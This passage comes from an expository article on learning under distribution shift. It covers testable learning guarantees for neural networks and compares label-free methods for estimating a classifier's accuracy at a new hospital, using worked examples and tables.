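For a single ReLU with a weight vector of length 1, the running time is polynomial in d only if ε is at least of order 1/log d. (The paper reverses this inequality by mistake.) The factor 2^(1/ε) is about 1,000 at ε = 0.1 and about 10^30 at ε = 0.01.

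The constant radius is more restrictive than it looks. A record with 100 entries of ±1 has length 10. Dividing every entry by 10 puts it in the unit ball, but a neuron whose weight vector has length 1 then receives inputs of about 0.1, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line. Restoring the original behavior requires weights ten times as large. Keeping the original record or enlarging the weights raises the degree by a factor of about 10, or √d for a record with d entries, and the running time becomes exponential in roughly √d.

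### Longer records and unbounded inputs

The paper's second algorithm avoids this exponential growth and also covers unbounded inputs, such as Gaussian ones. It requires the training marginal to be *strictly subexponential*, the same tail condition as in the theorem on smooth boundaries. This means that in every direction the tails fall at least as fast as exp(−c·s^(1+γ)) for some positive c and γ, so plain exponential tails are too heavy.

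The algorithm is the moment-matching learner from classification, except that it outputs the fitted polynomial's value, cut off at −M and M, instead of its sign. The proof replaces sandwiching polynomials with *uniform approximation*, which uses a single polynomial that stays within ε of the network everywhere in a ball of radius R but may be far off outside it. Nobody knows a general way to turn sandwiching polynomials into uniform approximations, or the reverse.

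A network whose first hidden layer has k neurons depends on at most k directions, so only a record's position along those directions affects the output. The ball is therefore in the space spanned by those directions, not in the full space of records. Inside the ball, the polynomial comes from a theorem of Jackson, as it did for smooth boundaries.

Outside the ball, the proof limits both the number of B's records and the squared difference on each one. Matching moments limits the number. Suppose that k = 1, R = 6 and B's tenth moment equals the Gaussian value of 945. Then at most 945/6^10 of B's records, about 16 in a million, lie outside the ball. Cutting off predictions at ±M limits the squared difference on each record. With M = 10, it is at most 400, so these records add at most about 0.006 to the mean squared difference.

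At A, the fitting step uses the polynomial without a cutoff, so its values outside the ball can grow roughly like e^R, up to logarithms in the exponent, because the degree has to grow about in proportion to R. The share of A's patients outside the ball falls like e^(−R^(1+γ)), which is fast enough to offset that growth for large R as long as γ is positive. With plain exponential tails, the two rates are about the same, and the proof fails.

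This argument only works if the degree grows almost linearly with R, which is a problem for deep networks. If we replace every neuron with a polynomial, the degrees of the layers multiply, and each layer could contribute its own factor of R. With sigmoids, only the first layer contributes one, because its outputs lie between 0 and 1 no matter how long the record is. The inputs to later layers therefore have a bound that depends only on the weights.

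### Running times by type of network

The table omits constants and assumes that the weight vectors of the first layer have length at most 1. W now bounds the sum of the absolute values of all later weights. The times for bounded inputs assume a ball of constant radius and also contain a factor polynomial in d, M and 1/ε. For unbounded inputs, the time is d raised to roughly the power in the last column.

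| Network | Degree ℓ of the polynomial | Time, bounded hypercontractive inputs | Exponent of d, strictly subexponential inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of sigmoids | log(W/ε) | polynomial in W/ε | (k·log M·log(W/ε))^O(1/γ) |
| Sigmoids, depth t | W^(t−2)·(t·log(W/ε))^(t−1) | 2^O(2^t·ℓ) | (k·log M·ℓ)^O(1/γ) |
| Single ReLU | 1/ε | 2^O(1/ε) | (log M/ε)^O(1/γ) |
| Any 1-Lipschitz activations, depth t | W^(t−1)·k^(3/2)/ε | (k + ℓ)^O(ℓ) | (k·log M·W^(t−1)/ε)^O(1/γ) |

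In the last row, every neuron may have its own activation, and none of the activations has to be given to the learner. The one-neuron case covers a point score that an unknown Lipschitz curve turns into a risk.

The running time grows very quickly with depth. For sigmoid networks with W = 10 and ε = 0.1, the degree is about 9 with one hidden layer, 1,900 with two and 625,000 with three, and for bounded inputs the running time is exponential in the degree.

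The shift adds little to this growth. For bounded inputs, the running times match the best known ones for learning the same networks without shift, which go back to *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* (2016). That earlier work doesn't require hypercontractivity because it doesn't involve a test. For a single ReLU with Gaussian inputs, statistical query algorithms need an exponent polynomial in 1/ε even without shift, so the last column can't improve much in that case either.

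### The distance to networks in use

The first algorithm outputs a weighted sum of kernel terms, one for each of A's reference records, and the second outputs a polynomial, so neither outputs a network. *Reliably Learning the ReLU in Polynomial Time* calls this *improper learning*, in which the learner may output any function that is fast to compute and predicts almost as well as the best function in the class. In practice, people train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, and the paper has no theorem about networks trained this way.

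For the first algorithm, this gap is probably smaller than it looks. The proof requires little of p̂ except that a weighted sum of the 2m features can represent it. Such a sum can also represent a network that A trained by gradient descent, to within ε, if the network's weights obey the bounds. The same steps should then show that the network's error at B is at most its error at A plus λ and a few multiples of ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't state this result.

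The weight bounds are the more serious obstacle. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each is tiny by current standards, but it has about 10,000 later weights. If they average 0.1 in absolute value, W is about 1,000. At ε = 0.1, the formulas then give a degree of about 760,000 for sigmoids and 10 billion for ReLUs. The analysis is surely pessimistic for many trained networks, which may be much smoother than the worst network with the same weight bounds, but nobody has proved a certificate that uses this extra smoothness.

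The paper contains no experiments, and as of October 2026 no one seems to have published a run of either test on real data. The main extensions of TDS learning in 2026 are for classifiers. They include the Chow filter of Chandrasekaran and colleagues and the shift multiaccuracy condition of Stavropoulos. Neither has a published version for real-valued networks.

Some bounds can be computed for an ordinary trained network, but they need more data from B. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) adds two terms to the network's training error. The first is an estimate of the shift in the inputs multiplied by the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. The second measures how much the labeling rule has changed, and estimating it takes labeled examples from both hospitals.

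## How well can accuracy be estimated without a certificate?

Suppose hospital A has trained an ordinary deep network and hospital B has several thousand records without outcomes. B probably can't get a useful certificate, because certificates exist only for networks whose weights stay within limits that networks in use rarely meet. B can still estimate the network's accuracy from its outputs on B's records. Researchers have proposed many estimators that do this without labels from B and with little more computation than running the network, but none has been proven accurate for shifts in general.

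### Estimates from confidence

A classification network usually outputs a probability for each class, and its *confidence* on a record is the largest of these. A network is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it is right on about 80% of the records where its confidence is 0.8. The average confidence of a calibrated network equals its accuracy, so the simplest estimator averages the network's confidence over B's records.

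Trained networks tend to be overconfident, though, and Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) found in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* that average confidence overestimates accuracy on shifted images. Their correction, *difference of confidences* (DoC), takes the network's measured accuracy at A and subtracts the drop in average confidence from A to B. The resulting estimate is accurate if the network is equally overconfident at both hospitals.

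Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, count records instead of averaging. Their method, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), has two steps:

1. On A's held-back labeled patients, find a threshold t such that the share of patients with confidence below t equals the network's error rate.
2. Estimate the error at B as the share of B's records with confidence below t.

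Here is an example with ten patients from each hospital:

| Hospital | Confidence on each patient | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.62 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.87, 0.74, 0.70, 0.66, 0.60 | 0.83 |

At A the network is wrong about two patients, whose predictions have confidence 0.93 and 0.62. ATC therefore needs a threshold with two of A's patients below it, and 0.80 works. Four of B's patients are below 0.80, so ATC estimates 60% accuracy at B. DoC gives 80% − 6% = 74%, and the average confidence gives 83%. The estimates differ by up to 23 points, and only labels from B could show which is closest.

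The threshold doesn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. One of A's two mistakes has confidence above it, and a correct prediction with confidence 0.75 is below it. These two cancel in the accuracy estimate, and ATC is accurate at B if such cases cancel there too.

Garg and colleagues prove that they cancel in a simple model. Suppose each record has a reliable entry, which always points to the right label with a strength spread evenly between 1 and 10, and an unreliable entry, which points to the right label for most of A's patients and the wrong label for the rest. The network's score for the right label is the strength of the reliable entry, plus 5 if the unreliable entry is right and minus 5 if it is wrong. Patients whose unreliable entry is wrong have scores between −4 and 5, and the network is wrong about the 4/9 of them with negative scores. All other patients have scores of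 at least 6. ATC puts its threshold at a score of 2 in either direction, because 4/9 of the patients with a wrong entry also have scores between −2 and 2. These two fractions match however many such patients there are, so the estimate stays exact even if their share rises from 10% at A to 90% at B.

But if the reliable entry never exceeds 6 at B, the scores of misled patients range only from −4 to 1. The network is then wrong about 80% of them, while ATC estimates that it is wrong about 60%.

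### Estimates from agreement

Two networks agree on a record if they predict the same class, and checking this takes no labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared hundreds of independently trained networks on more than 20 shifts. It plotted each pair's agreement rate on the original data against their rate on the shifted data, after converting both rates with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. On many shifts the points lie almost exactly on a line. When they do, the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, lie on nearly the same line.

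B can therefore fit the slope a and intercept b to the agreement rates and use them for accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy at B) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy at A) + b.

For images with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a network with 95% accuracy on clear images, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.3% in fog, compared with 87.4% from the line through the true accuracies.

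Saved copies from different stages of a single training run were enough to estimate accuracy within about 2 to 4 points on average, so the method doesn't require training hundreds of networks. But the match between the agreement line and the accuracy line seems specific to neural networks. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines differ for random forests and other classical methods.

B can check without labels whether the agreement rates fall on a line, but a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set for a standard collection of small photographs, the agreement rates fit a line almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Yet for a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, the method estimates 87.6% accuracy on the new ones, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%.

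### How large are the errors?

Studies usually report the mean absolute error, the average gap in percentage points between estimated and true accuracy. The figures from 2021 and 2022 are no longer current, but they include the failures that later methods are meant to fix.

Guillory and colleagues tested 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, on six natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. Assuming accuracy hadn't changed gave an average error of 23 points. Average confidence was off by 9.2 points and difference of confidences (DoC) by 7.2. A regression that used DoC to predict the drop in accuracy, fitted on artificially corrupted images with known labels, was off by 5.0. When the regression instead used the trained-classifier distance that Ben-David and colleagues had tried in 2006, it did little better than assuming no change. On ImageNet-A,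 a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, even the DoC regression was off by 38.9 points.

In the tests by Garg and colleagues, ATC was off by 0.8 points on natural shifts of ImageNet, compared with 5.8 for DoC. They also tested shifts in which a class contained new kinds of objects, as when a network that learned "dog" from some breeds has to recognize others. ATC still did better than the other methods on these shifts, but its error rose from 4.2 to 11.4 points on one dataset when the kinds were new, and reached 18.3 on another.

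Baek and colleagues also tested their method on Camelyon17, which has tissue images from several hospitals and so comes closest to the problem of A and B. Neither accuracies nor agreement rates fell on a line there. The agreement method's estimates were off by 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for ATC and 13.3 for average confidence. On photographs from wildlife cameras, where the check also failed, average confidence did slightly better than the agreement method.

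More recent comparisons haven't produced a clear winner. *ALSA* (2025) proposes estimators that use the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Its results for networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs include two new test sets (10.1 and 10.2) and a set of artificially corrupted images (10C). The entries are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

| Test set | Average confidence | DoC | ATC | Optimal transport (COT) | ALSA-E | ALSA-G |
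|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 | 3.02 | 2.83 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 7.97 | 7.84 | 4.59 | 6.20 | 0.61 | 4.19 |
| CIFAR-10C | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 5.09 | 4.18 |

A different method performs best in each row. On corrupted images, the best is ATC, from 2022. B would have to choose a method without knowing which row its data resemble.

DoC is well behind ATC in this table, but *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) reports that DoC performed very well under covariate shift. That study also adapted methods from calibration and from the estimation of class proportions to predict accuracy. Under *label shift*, where the class proportions change but the distribution of records within each class does not, the adapted methods were erratic, and some failed badly.

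The mix of classes matters in medical images too. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests accuracy estimates on cardiac images from only the two rarest classes. With the usual confidence score, average confidence was off by 15.1 points, DoC by 14.4 and ATC by 3.2. Making the correction separately for each class reduced DoC's error to 5.1 points. But ATC's error rose to 18.8 points when it used the energy score instead, so the choice of score can decide whether the estimate is useful.

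In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), average confidence estimated accuracy less well as the mix of predicted classes moved away from the training mix. An estimator that used the training proportions as its reference stayed within 10 points of the true accuracy in most cases.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures. Existing estimators take all their evidence from the network under evaluation, and a shift can bias that network's outputs. The paper adds evidence from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data. This helps if the foundation model is reliable on B's data, which B again can't verify without labels.

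With outcomes for just 500 randomly chosen patients, B could measure the error to within about six percentage points at 95% confidence, whatever the shift. The estimators are often closer than that on familiar benchmarks, but B has no guarantee that they will be as close on its own data.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

The next example has two possible worlds with the same labeled data from A and the same unlabeled data from B. Each record is a single test reading, high or low, and the classifier treats patients with a high reading. Out of 100 patients at A:

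| | High reading | Low reading |
|---|---|---|
| Needs treatment | 45 | 5 |
| Doesn't need treatment | 20 | 30 |

The classifier classifies 45 + 30 = 75 of them correctly. At B, 85 of every 100 patients have a high reading. What is the classifier's accuracy at B?

Under covariate shift, patients with the same reading are equally likely to need treatment at either hospital. The classifier is then right about 45/65 of patients with high readings and 30/35 of those with low ones, so its accuracy at B is 72%. Under label shift, more of B's patients need treatment, but the chance of a high reading is still 90% for patients who need treatment and 40% for those who don't. For 85 of every 100 patients to have high readings, 90 must need treatment. The classifier is right about the 81 who need treatment and have high readings and the 6 who don't need it and have low readings, so its accuracy is 87%.

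The inputs and the network's confidences are identical in the two cases. If the network is calibrated at A, average confidence and DoC both give 72%, which is 15 points too low under label shift. An estimator that gave 87% would be wrong under covariate shift.

Garg and colleagues prove this in general. Even if B knows A's full distribution and its own marginal, it can determine the accuracy of every classifier only if that knowledge and the assumptions about the shift determine how likely each label is for each record at B. Suppose two sets of label probabilities remain possible. Take a classifier that, wherever they differ, predicts a label that is more likely under the second set than under the first. Its accuracy is higher under the second set, and B cannot determine from unlabeled data which set is correct. Estimating the accuracy of one particular network may require less, because the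 remaining possibilities could all give that network the same accuracy.

Under covariate shift, *importance weighting* can estimate accuracy at B. It weights each of A's labeled patients by how much more common that kind of patient is at B, then computes the weighted accuracy, as in the 72% calculation. But every kind of patient at B has to occur at A, and the weights are hard to estimate when records have many entries. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on accuracy estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change comes from. In practice, a different population and faulty data can occur together.

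This argument also applies to TDS learning, because its error bound includes the joint error λ. In the example, λ is 53% under covariate shift and 38% under label shift. Adding the training error of 25% brings the usual bound above 60% in both cases, so accepting the test set would give no useful guarantee.

### Searching for a classifier that disagrees

In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) observe that confidence-based estimators often overstate accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy is lower. They look for an upper bound on the error instead.

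For the network ĥ and another classifier h′, their *disagreement discrepancy* is the rate at which the two disagree at B minus the rate at which they disagree at A. If h′ were the true labeling rule, this difference would be exactly the increase in ĥ's error. So they train a *critic*, a classifier that agrees with ĥ on A's records as often as possible but disagrees with it on B's. Rejectron makes a similar search, and the localized discrepancy has the same formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound is

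error at B ≤ measured error at A + measured discrepancy of the critic + √( (n_A + 4n_B)·log(1/δ) / (2·n_A·n_B) ),

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of records. With 5,000 records from each hospital and δ = 1%, the last term is 4.8 points. If the error at A is 5% and the critic's discrepancy is 12%, the bound on the error at B is about 22%.

The bound depends on an unproved assumption that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. This assumption can fail if the true rule is too complicated for the class of critics, or if training doesn't find the strongest critic in that class. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics whose inputs are the network's internal features or final outputs. They cite evidence that such simple functions can come close to the true rule even under large shifts. But they point out that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound.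 B can't verify it without labels, which it doesn't have.

The experiments covered image benchmarks with drops in accuracy of up to 70%. Rosenfeld and Garg report that the bound held "effectively 100% of the time", with a few violations, all for one type of learned representation. This is strong evidence that the bound holds under similar shifts, but it doesn't give the probability that the bound will fail at a new hospital. One would expect the bound to be less reliable for a network trained to make A's and B's features indistinguishable, since the critic then has few differences between them to use.

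A bound that is nearly always valid is looser than an estimate. *ODD* (2025), a successor, gets closer to the true accuracy on average, but its bounds are valid somewhat less often. They are still valid more often than those of earlier methods.

Ginsberg and colleagues (2023) use trained disagreement to test for harmful shift. They train new classifiers to match A's classifier on the training data but contradict it on the records under test. They do this for fresh records from A and for records from B, and raise an alarm if the new classifiers disagree with A's clearly more often on the records from B. Comparing against A's fresh records limits false alarms when nothing has changed, much as completeness does in TDS learning. The method has no counterpart to soundness, because the lack of an alarm may only mean that training failed to find a disagreement that exists.

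### The suitability filter

The *suitability filter* gives the kind of answer B would get from a TDS learner. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, fix a margin m and ask whether the classifier's accuracy at B is at most m below its accuracy at A. The filter answers "suitable" or "inconclusive":

1. On separate labeled data from A, fit a logistic regression that predicts from the network's outputs, such as its confidence, how likely each prediction is to be correct.
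2. Average these probabilities over A's test records and over B's records.
3. Answer "suitable" only if a statistical test rules out a drop larger than m.

This is a *non-inferiority test*, which drug trials use to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. Its starting assumption is that the drop is too large, so a small sample gives an "inconclusive" result.

For instance, suppose the estimated accuracy is 92% at A and 90.5% at B, with 2,000 records from each and m = 5 points. If the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, the estimated drop is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.5. Even allowing for that error, the drop is well below m, so the filter returns "suitable".

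The test accounts only for sampling error. If the regression overstates the classifier's accuracy at B by 10 points, the true drop is 11.5 points, and more records would make the wrong answer look more certain. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can't ensure calibration at B without assumptions about the shift. If B's patients are a subgroup of A's, one can calibrate the regression on many subgroups at once. Otherwise, they suggest regular quality checks and a stricter margin, which also require some knowledge of how wrong the regression can be at B.

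About 29,000 experiments used images and text with natural shifts. On satellite images, the filter detected every accuracy drop of more than three points.

### A proven bound for data from the same source

Some certificates for neural networks need no assumption about the labeling rule, because they apply only to new data from the same source. To certify an error rate of at most 5% among accepted images, Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to 92.9% test accuracy and let it abstain when its output was too uncertain.

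The method tries several thresholds on 1,000 labeled calibration images. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the chosen threshold accepted 846 of these images, and the network got 15 of those wrong, an error rate of 1.8%. The certified upper limit is 4.03% because it accounts for chance and for the choice among 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. At an error rate of 4.03%, the probability of 15 or fewer mistakes would be only 0.05/315. On 10,000 test images, the same threshold accepted 84.8%, and the network got 2.05% of those wrong.

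Fewer labels lead to more abstentions. With 250 calibration images, the entropy rule had to abstain on about 29% of test images to certify the 5% target. A score based on the distance between an image's features and the average for its predicted class couldn't certify the target at all.

The proof requires the calibration images and the new images to be drawn independently from one population. Gogulapati writes that the experiments can't verify this even for CIFAR-10's official test set, and that the name shouldn't suggest protection against shift, because the study contains no shifted data. For B, the certificate therefore has the same limit as A's ordinary validation, while a PQ learner's guarantee covers any test marginal.

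### The methods side by side

In the table, "any classifier with scores" means one that reports a measure of confidence with each prediction. A TDS learner is the only one of these methods with a proven error bound for an arbitrary test marginal, but the proof assumes more about the training data and the labeling rule than users of deep networks usually know.

| Method | Main assumption | What it promises | Models | Known failures |
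|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Confident mistakes and unconfident correct predictions still cancel at B | An estimate | Any classifier with scores | Off by up to 18 points when classes contain new kinds of objects |
| DoC | The network is equally overconfident at A and B | An estimate | Any classifier with scores | Off by about 39 points on photographs chosen to fool classifiers |
| Agreement on a line | Accuracies follow the same line as agreement rates | An estimate and a partial check | Groups of neural networks | Off by about 4 points on CIFAR-10.2, although the check passed |
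| Disagreement discrepancy | The critic's discrepancy is at least that of the true rule | An upper bound on error, if the assumption holds | Deep networks | A few invalid bounds, for one type of representation |
| Trained-disagreement test | Training can find a harmful disagreement if one exists | Few false alarms when nothing has changed | Classifiers that one can retrain | No error bound when there is no alarm |
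| Suitability filter | Estimated correctness is accurate on average at B | A small chance of wrongly answering "suitable" | Any classifier with scores | Wrong answers if the regression is miscalibrated at B |
| ShiftGuard's thresholds | New data come from the calibration source | A proven error bound on accepted images | Any classifier with scores | No guarantee under shift |
| TDS learning | Small λ for a simple concept class, and a well-behaved training marginal | A proven bound on test error after acceptance, for any test marginal | Outputs of special learners, or any classifier with the Chow test | Rejects harmless shifts, often takes impractical time, and has a weak bound when labels are noisy |
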